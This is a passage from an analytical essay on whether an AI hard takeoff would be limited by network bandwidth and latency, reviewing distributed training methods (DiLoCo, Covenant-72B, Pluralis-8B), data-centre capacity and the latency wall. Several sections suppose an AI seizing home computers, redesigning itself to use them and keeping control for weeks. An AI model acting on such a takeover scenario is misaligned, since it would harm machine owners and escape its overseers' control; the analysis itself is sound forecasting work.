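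The results of late 2026 go much further. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, without randomness and in time proportional to the number of possible links. Bernard Chazelle had come very close in 2000, and *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in a catalogue of unsolved problems, still listed the last step as open in August 2026. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). On 25 November, Google posted six papers by its Cogentic system, one of which proves a faster guaranteed running time for factoring. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that people contributed nothing after the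 initial prompt.

The spanning-tree result has limited relevance to slow networks. It reduces the total work on one machine, and Chazelle's method was already so close to the optimum that the gain on any real network would be tiny. A much older method is more useful for scattered machines. In 1926 the Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka, who was planning an electricity network, had every town choose its cheapest link to another town. Linked towns then form a group, and each group chooses its cheapest link to another group. The number of groups at least halves every round, so a million towns need at most 20 rounds. This method does more total work than the new one, but its longest chain of dependent steps is far shorter.

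None of the four AI results was an attempt to reduce communication between machines. But they show that AI can find better algorithms for problems that had stumped experts for decades, and there is no obvious reason why communication should be an exception. It is in some ways an easy target, because a program can automatically measure the traffic and running time of each attempt, as AlphaEvolve's tests do. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents that worked with cryptographers and found cheaper attacks on an old key size, so the improvements can be practical as well as theoretical. However, a better method may not exist, and where a proven lower bound applies, an AI would have to change the task.

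### Which comes first, the redesign or the hardware?

Finney worried that an AI might need the internet's computing power before it could redesign itself to use that power. The evidence now favours the reply that skill at designing software would be enough. The agents that helped Lu didn't need a network of captured computers to adapt CADO-NFS. Most of the techniques for tolerating bad networks are in textbooks, so an AI would often only need to apply a known method. It could also test a redesign on the machines it already had by adding artificial delay and packet loss to the links between them, as engineers routinely do inside a cluster. A test on a hundred machines may miss problems that appear on a hundred thousand, but an AI could expand gradually and fix them as they came up.

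The AI could also benefit before it had redesigned everything. Suppose a round of self-improvement takes thirty days on its cluster, and a third of the work is already independent tasks, like sieving. Moving those tasks to scattered machines would cut the round to about twenty days without changing the AI's design. It could use the time saved to work on the parts that are harder to divide.

Finney's problem is more serious if the AI has to change its own neural network. An AI can rewrite the software that runs its network without changing the network's learned parameters. But if tolerating slow links required a different structure, such as one with fewer exchanges between layers, the AI would probably have to train a new network or retrain much of the old one. It would have to do this on the hardware it already had. If the training took three months on the original cluster, the scattered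 machines could not run the new network until then, however quickly the AI had designed it.

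## How well can models be trained and run over the internet today?

Synchronously training a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 machines with 100-megabit connections would take about a century, because the machines would exchange full gradients at every step. Since 2023, engineers have trained models with hundreds or thousands of times less traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the new methods. Large companies can train one model across several of their own sites, and communities can train models over the internet without central control. The second use is much closer to the case Rogers and Yudkowsky argued about, which involved scattered machines.

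### Training in rounds

In local-update training, each site takes many steps alone, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. A site can be one server or a whole cluster. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that this works for small language models. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site copies the shared model, whose parameters are *θ* (theta).
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps, without contacting the others. Site *i* ends up with the parameters *θᵢ*.
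3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, Δᵢ = *θ* − *θᵢ*, and an all-reduce gives every site the average, Δ.
4. An "outer optimiser", a rule for turning Δ into an adjustment, updates the shared model, and the next round begins.

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from *θ*. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The average change is 0.09, so the new shared value is 0.91, the average of the four. DiLoCo produced better models with a rule called Nesterov momentum, which also remembers earlier rounds:

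*v* ← *μv* + Δ, then *θ* ← *θ* − *η*(Δ + *μv*)

Here *v* is the accumulated movement, *μ* sets how much of it to keep, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If several rounds push a parameter in the same direction, it moves further than the latest average alone would take it.

In the main experiment, a model with 150 million parameters first went through 24,000 ordinary training steps. Eight sites then trained it for another 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, meaning it was about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. Synchronous training with the same data and amount of computation had a slightly worse perplexity of 15.30 and used 500 times the traffic.

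Exchanging results every 1,000 local steps instead of every 50 cut traffic twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

Adding sites helped much less than running more steps in sequence. Going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times the computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A single copy that ran eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but needed eight times as long. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, and Douillard and colleagues measured progress in steps, not in hours on a slow network.

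### Sending less and waiting less

In the original method, all the sites stop at the end of a round and send everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) instead split the model into fragments of three layers and exchanged one fragment at a time, which spread the traffic out. The sites kept training while a fragment was in transit and mixed in the result when it arrived. Each site also rounded its numbers to 4 bits before sending them.

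The researchers tested this method by training a model of one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of text across two sites, which exchanged each fragment of the model every 100 steps. The sites exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for synchronous training, and the resulting model predicted text as well as one trained synchronously. The researchers estimated that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, synchronous training would take 1,097 hours and the new method 8.75 hours. With unlimited bandwidth, both would take 6.75 hours.

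Results could arrive up to ten steps late while raising the model's error by less than 0.2%. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the only evidence is a simulation, which suggests that sites could spend 95% of their time computing on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas synchronous training would need about 300 gigabits per second. Bigger models don't need much more bandwidth under this scheme because each step takes longer, which leaves more time to exchange data.

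Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed their updates much further with a method called SparseLoCo. Out of every 4,096 parameter changes, a site sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits. Sites also exchange updates every 30 steps instead of every step, which brings the total reduction to about 4,400-fold.

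Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found that leaving numbers out harmed a model more than rounding them. SparseLoCo limits the harm by recording what it leaves out and adding most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that recurs every round eventually becomes large enough to send.

### The 100-billion-parameter example

If the 1,024 machines in the earlier example take 500 local steps of ten seconds each and then exchange updates at 4 bits per parameter, each round involves 5,000 seconds of computing. An update is 50 GB, and in an all-reduce each machine sends about twice that, or 800 billion bits. This takes 8,000 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 800 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. Latency adds about a second.

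The full run of 100,000 steps has 200 rounds. If the machines wait for each exchange, the run takes about 30 days on the slower links and 13 on the faster ones. On the faster links, they could avoid most of the waiting by exchanging the model in fragments. The model's 100 layers would make about 33 fragments of three layers, each taking 24 seconds to exchange. Each fragment's result would arrive less than three steps late, a delay that did little harm in the tests. On the slower links, the exchange takes longer than the computing, so the machines would have to wait whatever they did.

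This calculation leaves out the loss of quality from using many sites. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI took the figure from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one site to produce an equally good model, and 1,024 sites would need nearly four times as much.

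The 30 days would then become almost four months, about ten times as long as the computing would take on an ideal network. On the faster links, with overlapped exchange, the slowdown would be about fourfold. Both figures are rough because nobody has confirmed the pattern at a thousand sites. Still, they are far below the factor of 730 that Rogers's guess implied. Grouping the machines into eight clusters would reduce the loss of quality to the original factor of 1.5.

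Each machine also has to hold the whole model. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so these machines are expensive servers with several AI chips, not home computers.

### Lost packets and lost machines

TCP resends missing packets, so they could slow training a lot but wouldn't cause any data to be lost. At 1% packet loss and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a single classic TCP connection would need six and a half days for each exchange in the example above. To go faster, the sites would need BBR or many connections at once.

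Sites training a model together could also continue without the missing data. In one of the original DiLoCo experiments, some updates randomly failed to arrive, and a site whose update was lost continued from its own parameters. Even when each update had a 50% chance of being lost, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. In *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025), Erez Weintraub, Ron Banner and Ariel Orda tested a method designed to tolerate the loss of individual packets. Losing 10% of packets at random changed the perplexity of a seven-billion-parameter model by at most 0.8%. Losses on the internet often come in bursts, which may be harder to tolerate than random ones.

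*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which sites never wait for each other, so training can continue when machines fail or fall behind. A central program combines fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. The paper compares this design to the trade-off between consistency and availability in the CAP theorem. Synchronous training keeps every site's copy of the model consistent, so one failure can stop everything, whereas this system keeps running by letting the copies differ slightly.

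One simulation had 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure somewhere every 26 seconds. The chips spent 88% of their time on useful work when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58% under synchronous training, even with software that could drop failed chips and continue. The two methods produced five-billion-parameter models that scored about the same on tests of language and vision.

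Never waiting for slower sites can make the model worse. In a test that combined fast and slow chips, the chips were busy 84% of the time when the central program waited for all eight sites. When it moved on as soon as one site was ready, the chips were always busy, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period, so that more sites could contribute, raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

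Another test resembles Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that picks up spare machines as it goes. Training started with four sites, and up to twelve more joined and left as if on a day-night cycle. The extra sites cut training time by 38%, compared with a possible maximum of 50%. Synchronous training with the same extra machines cut it by only 20%.

These failures and absences were simulated, but Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across data centres in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Companies may eventually do this on a far larger scale over dedicated lines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites.

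### Models trained over the public internet

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in an early large run over the internet. The run used up to 14 sites with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The sites computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 82% of the time.

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described it as the largest run of its kind. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants did, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. A validator tested whether updates improved the model on a small sample of data, which made cheating harder. Participation was lower than planned at one stage, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

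The sites computed for 20 minutes per round and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. Lidin and colleagues say each node downloaded at less than 500 megabits per second and uploaded at less than 110, but those speeds seem too slow for a 70-second exchange. Each update is about 2 GB even after compression, so a site would need 143 seconds to upload its own at 110 megabits per second and ten minutes to download 19 others at 500. The figures fit better if the limits applied separately to each of a site's eight chips. If they applied to a whole site, it would spend only about 62% of its time computing.

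The finished model is comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta used nearly twice as much training text, and the two teams used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the network.

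Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score best, is better suited to slow links. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and scattered machines can do it with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, with the help of more than 800 machines. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

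### Models too large for one machine

A home computer can't hold a whole large model, so several have to share one. The earlier example split every layer between two machines, which required 200 exchanges per token. A pipeline needs far fewer because each machine holds several consecutive layers and passes its output to the next, so each token needs only one transfer per machine.

Pipelines also work better as models grow, a pattern known as the square-cube law. If a layer is *n* numbers wide, a machine sends *n* numbers per token but does roughly *n*² multiplications. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computing, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time on communication. Epoch AI attributes this point to the 2023 paper on SWARM, a system for running pipelines on unreliable machines.

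Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used a pipeline to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections. The system divided the model into seven stages and kept several copies of each, so that if one machine dropped out, another copy of its stage could take over the work. It kept the copies of each stage roughly in agreement by occasionally averaging a small part of their parameters in the background.

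The machines would still have spent most of their time sending activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The design therefore restricts activations to a small set of patterns that every machine knows in advance. Each machine then sends only the amount of each pattern, which is about a hundredth of the data. The restriction is part of the network's structure, so an AI that adopted it would first have to retrain on its original hardware, which is the problem Finney described.

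Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the computing power of its machines, it was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and its error stayed close to that of a model trained in one place. Machines left 607 times, or about once every 95 minutes. Avraham and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3 405B run was interrupted about every three hours, but that run had 16,384 chips, so each machine in the internet run was far less reliable. In smaller tests, training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others. It got worse when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part in the averaging, and recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

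Running a finished model over the internet is much slower. BigScience's *Petals* is software that lets volunteers each hold part of a model and generate text together. It produces up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B and up to 4 with the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

The difference comes mainly from how many steps must happen in sequence. In training, the text already exists, so a pipeline can process thousands of tokens at once and keep every machine busy. When a model writes, each token must pass through the whole pipeline before the next can start, because the next depends on it. At six tokens per second, each token has about 170 milliseconds, enough for only three 50-millisecond handovers between machines. Compression would not help much, since these messages are already small.

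Even so, this is much faster than the earlier example, in which a model with split layers took ten seconds per token. At 6 tokens per second, a single chain of reasoning could reach 15.6 million tokens in a month, sixty times as many as in that example. The machines could also work on many separate conversations at once, although each would still progress slowly.

### The gap to the frontier

The main experiments used very different numbers of machines and kinds of links. The table's reductions in traffic are relative to sending uncompressed data at every step. For Pluralis-8B, the reduction covers only data passed between stages.

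| Run | Sites | Links | Reduction in traffic | Quality | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLoCo, 150 million parameters | 8 | no slow link tested | 500-fold | slightly better than synchronous training | Douillard and colleagues, 2023 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 1 billion | 2 | 1 Gbit/s (estimated) | 400-fold | equal | Douillard and colleagues, 2025 |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | up to 14 | internet | about 400-fold | no direct comparison | Lidin and colleagues |
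| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | up to 20 | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | about 4,400-fold | similar to Llama 2 70B | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B, 8.6 billion | 330 machines | internet | about 100-fold | slightly worse | Avraham and colleagues |

Training Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, at about six per parameter for every token. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within that range, so it did not close the gap.

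Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit training runs over the internet. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication with only two of the available techniques, exchanging numbers infrequently and rounding them to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that rounding to 4 bits and leaving out some of the numbers would allow a model eight times larger, trained with 64 times the computing, over the same links.

The harder problem is finding enough hardware. The computing used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether this is realistic, Epoch AI looked at other large networks. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The Bitcoin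 network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, which was still frontier scale at the end of 2025.

From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more computing than they did in 2025, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent. At 20-fold growth a year, runs would reach 50 times the 2025 level in 1.3 years and 5,000 times in 2.8. Five and a half years at that rate would require 14 million times more computing, far above Epoch AI's upper estimate, so its main conclusion, that internet runs won't catch up this decade, seems even more likely to be right.

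An AI that took over computers would not have to persuade volunteers to join, so it might gather more hardware than Folding@home did. But most of it would be ordinary computers with little memory, and the AI would have to keep control of them for weeks while they sent unusual amounts of data.

### Rogers and Yudkowsky after 25 years

Rogers argued that an AI's data would be too interdependent to distribute over a loose network. Training a large neural network looked like a good example, because every step changes every parameter and the next step depends on all the changes. DiLoCo uses a different calculation, rather than a faster version of the same one, and produces a different model of about the same quality. This is the kind of substitution Yudkowsky had in mind.

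But people took years to design most of these methods. DiLoCo is a variant of federated averaging, which Google researchers published in 2017 for training models on phones, and DiLoCo's successors appeared over the three years after it. The results show that training can tolerate slow networks, but not how quickly an AI could have worked this out for itself. An AI today would not need to, since the methods and some of the code are public.

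Rogers was right that an organisation with a choice would prefer good links. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep building data centres because these are more efficient, and Prime Intellect, which had pioneered training over the internet, ran its larger INTELLECT-3 project centrally. An AI with access to a single well-connected cluster that was big enough would have the same reason to stay there.

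## Would a takeoff need more than one data centre?

In 2001 Rogers and Yudkowsky compared an AI in a basement with an AI spread across the internet. Companies have since built single sites that each hold more AI computing power than a leading laboratory had in total two years earlier. If a hard takeoff could happen inside one of these sites, slow links between distant machines would not limit it, and only delays within the site would matter.

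### How much one site holds

Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than 10 km apart. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order could be different.

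Epoch AI also estimates computing capacity, which it expresses as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. By its estimates, the record for one site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. It expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in July. Its list of recent articles, *Our latest work*, describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November.

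An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A million of them running at 30% of that speed would do 3 × 10^20 operations a second. They could repeat the training of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations, in 19 hours. Training Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10^26 operations and would take them 19 days.

A whole laboratory still has more computing than a single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving customers. The other half, about 870,000 H100s, covered all its research and training, and one site held nearly that much five months later. A takeoff that needed only as much computing as OpenAI's entire research effort in 2025 could therefore fit in one place, if the owner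 used the whole site for it.

### Sites joined by private fibre

The largest companies are nevertheless linking their sites, mainly because they cannot find enough land and electricity in one place. Microsoft has connected its new data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, says that training the newest models takes the infrastructure of several data centres. Arjun Singh, an engineer at Google, writes that training now needs more power and space than one data centre has. Both companies sell cloud computing and may benefit if people believe this, but they have also spent heavily on fibre, including 120,000 miles of it in Microsoft's network for AI.

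Other links are much shorter. @Scale's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026) describes how Meta is joining buildings within 5 to 10 km of one another in New Albany, Ohio, into a single training cluster. Some routes carry more than 200,000 fibres. In 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported that Google was upgrading four sites with faster fibre, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings.

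Companies rarely publish the data rates of these links, and Microsoft's announcements give none for Atlanta and Wisconsin. DriveNets, a network supplier, reports 111.2 terabits per second between two sites of the company WhiteFiber that are 83 km apart. A round trip takes 0.9 milliseconds, within 8% of the minimum for light in fibre. This link could transmit the 200 GB gradient of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example in 14 milliseconds.

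Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each site would hold a full copy. The links would carry 6,000 terabits per second, so an exchange between sites would take about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds of travel time. Since the sites would compute for nearly five seconds between exchanges, the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

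Nobody has built such a network, but Nvidia has tested the same basic method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Extending the plan across an ocean would be difficult, because the links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Within one continent, though, a rich company could buy enough bandwidth.

A company that kept to one campus would lose some computing power. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI forecast that a single campus could support a training run of up to 3 × 10^29 operations by 2030, and a network of sites up to 2 × 10^30. The difference is about sevenfold, which is only about fourteen months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. But in a takeoff lasting weeks, nobody would have time to build another campus, so the AI would have to run on about a seventh of the hardware or use the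 network.

### Could ten chips be enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a takeoff might need hardly any of this hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models lack the human brain's "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He regards the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for its design to fit in a small genome, yet able to invent farming, science and computers without modification. He expects that if researchers found a similar algorithm, one gaming graphics chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch.

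Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and a training run to take a couple of weeks. He thinks the new method would need a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is 2 × 10^22 operations, which would take ten H100s 23 days at full speed, or about two and a half months at 30% of full speed. His time estimate is therefore somewhat optimistic, but even if meeting it took several times as many chips, they would fit in one rack.

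He also expects that once the new method starts to look impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of research and happen within two years. He compares the result to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. If each copy needed one gaming chip to run at human speed, a million copies running at that speed would fit in one of today's largest data centres.

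The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much computing a brain-like AI needs. Byrnes bases it largely on his own views about which computations the brain performs, and neuroscientists do not agree on how the cortex works. One commenter objected that arithmetic is the wrong measure, because brains depend on a huge number of connections, many of them long. The commenter also cited a calculation by OpenAI's o3 model, which they had not checked, that matching a brain would take 5,000 modern chips. If that figure were right, the hardware for a takeoff would no longer fit in a basement, but it would still be only 0.5% of a million-chip site.

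Another commenter, whom others in the discussion call Ryan, argued that researchers would first have a weaker, less efficient version of any new method, which they would run on the largest clusters available and combine with language models. He expected someone to use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He estimated from the game-playing program AlphaZero that going from a skilled human level to far above the best humans takes 30 to 300 times more computing.

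Byrnes replied that a brain-like AI would do little that language models can't until it was nearly finished, so big clusters wouldn't spend long running a weaker version. He also thought that training it to imitate human text would hold it back. But he underestimated language models. He expected them to remain research aids like search engines and code editors, and by November 2026 they had supplied the main ideas for new theorems. They could now help find the kind of algorithm he describes, and they already run on the largest clusters.

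Recent spending supports Ryan's view that developers will use as much hardware as they can get. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. That share may grow.

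Developers want more hardware, but a takeoff may not need it. A company with five sites will use all five if that gives it an advantage over its rivals, even if its AI could improve itself on one. Communication between sites hardly matters if Byrnes is right, and matters more if Ryan is. Even then, the machines would mostly be in large data centres with excellent connections, very different from the captured home computers that Rogers and Yudkowsky discussed.

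### A million training steps

Delays inside one building can also add up. Suppose several machines train the 100-layer model from the earlier example, again splitting every layer between them. Training needs four exchanges per layer instead of two, because the machines also work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient. A run of a million steps then has 400 million exchanges, one after another. The exchanges alone take about 1.1 hours at 10 microseconds each, or about 230 days at 50 milliseconds each.

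The next table extends this example to some of the links described above. The last column shows the wait if each side holds a whole copy of the model, so each step needs only about two trips across the link. The delays are one-way, and the table leaves out the time taken to send the data.

| Link | Delay | Total wait if the machines split every layer | Total wait with a whole model on each side |
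| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a building | 10 microseconds | 1.1 hours | 20 seconds |
| Across a 10 km campus | 50 microseconds | 5.6 hours | 100 seconds |
| WhiteFiber's two sites, 83 km | 0.45 milliseconds | 2.1 days | 15 minutes |
| Atlanta to Wisconsin, 1,100 km | at least 5.6 milliseconds | 26 days | 3.1 hours |
| Between continents | 50 milliseconds | 230 days | 28 hours |

A company could split the layers across a campus without losing much time. Over longer distances, giving each site a whole copy of the model would work better, as in Epoch AI's plan. Local-update training, which also works over the public internet, would cut the wait further. If the sites exchanged results only every 500 steps, the 28 hours in the last row would fall to about three minutes.

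### The latency wall

More chips can shorten the computing in each step, but they cannot remove the 400 million consecutive waits. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could get before such delays made it impossible.

They counted two large matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or four in all. On an Nvidia A100 chip, even a tiny multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds. Sending the result to other chips also takes microseconds, so they allowed 9 microseconds for the two together. If a model has *L* layers, *t* is the delay per multiplication, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data and *b* is the number of tokens in each batch (the data for one training step), then

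shortest possible run = 4·*L*·*t*·(*D*/*b*)

The first part is the minimum length of a step, and *D*/*b* is the number of steps. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The largest possible model would then have about 440 trillion parameters and take 2 × 10^31 operations to train. This limit, which they called the latency wall, is 40,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run.

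A hard takeoff might not allow three months for each run, and the limit on a run's total computing falls quickly as the time gets shorter. Halving the time halves the number of steps and therefore the amount of data. The model has to shrink in proportion, so the total computing falls to a quarter. The next table applies the formula to shorter runs and compares the results with what a million H100s could do at 30% of full speed.

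| Length of run | Latency wall (operations) | Capacity of a million H100s (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 1 week | 1 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1 day | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1 hour | 5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |

In a training run of a day or more, the site would exhaust its computing power long before it reached the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that delays start to waste the chips' time once a run reaches about a ninth of the wall's size, which for this site would mean runs shorter than about two hours. Under these assumptions, an AI could not train a new GPT-4 from scratch every hour, even with unlimited chips. It could still make smaller changes to an existing model in that time.

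Within a single site, bandwidth would slow training sooner than latency. For the H100 servers of 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that moving data would start to slow three-month training runs at about 2 × 10^28 operations, a thousandth of the limit set by latency. By the same scaling, a million H100s would lose efficiency on any run shorter than a few weeks. Unlike the latency limit, the bandwidth limit would not stop the run, because adding more chips and links would still speed it up.

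### What has changed since 2024

These limits depend heavily on batch size. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the model, just as a bigger opinion poll better predicts an election result. Up to a point called the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so more of the work can happen at once. Beyond that point, the extra accuracy hardly helps. The wall rises with the square of the batch size, so a batch ten times larger raises it a hundredfold.

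A batch size of four million tokens now looks too low for the largest runs. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens. It also cites a 2025 finding by Bergsma and colleagues that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of dataset size. Extending that pattern to a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens gives batches of 1.1 billion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, and if the true figure is much lower, the largest runs will need many more steps.

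If the pattern holds, a million H100s could train efficiently in runs as short as about three hours, compared with a few weeks under the 2024 assumptions. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan relies on these larger batches. It calls for 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, which is past the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected data movement to become a problem. But Epoch AI assumed that engineers had already solved the communication problems inside each site.

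Networks within sites have also improved. The H100 servers in the 2024 analysis joined eight chips by very fast links. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack in Atlanta joins up to 72 chips, and chips in different racks can exchange data at 800 gigabits per second, twice the rate in the 2024 analysis. Newer chips also calculate faster, which offsets some of this gain because they finish their work sooner and then wait for data.

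Microsoft calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and gave the building two storeys to shorten its cables. But 100 metres of fibre adds only half a microsecond of delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a typical multiplication in the large training runs of 2024 took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so network delays of a few microseconds made little difference to training. Shorter cables are more useful for running a finished model, where each multiplication is much smaller.

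### How fast one copy can write

A model generates each token only after finishing the one before. If it has 100 layers, with two multiplications per layer taking 9 microseconds each, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. That limits one copy to about 550 tokens a second, close to the 500 in the earlier example of a model split between neighbouring machines. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that delays might fall tenfold at most without a major change in technology, which would raise the limit to about 5,500.

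The chips also have to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 GB, and an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second. Eight H100s sharing the reading need 3.7 milliseconds per token. With the delays added, they can produce about 180 tokens a second. With 72 chips on equally fast links, the reading takes 0.4 milliseconds and the speed rises to about 450 tokens a second. Adding more chips helps very little, because the delays now take up most of the time.

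A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* made the same point about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which very fast reasoning models drive a takeoff. The commenter argued that such models need large groups of tightly linked chips, and that ordinary H100 servers could train a large model but not run it at high speed. A million chips in small, loosely connected groups might therefore do a great deal of work in total without any one copy of the model running quickly.

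Special hardware and software can raise these speeds. In November 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B, a model four times the size of the one in the example. Because its chips are the size of a dinner plate, much of the traffic that would otherwise cross cables stays within one chip. In speculative decoding, a software technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in one pass through its layers. At 969 tokens a second, a single chain of reasoning could reach 2.5 billion tokens in a month, about 160 times as many as Petals could produce over the public internet.

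## Can many separate copies of an AI avoid the limit?

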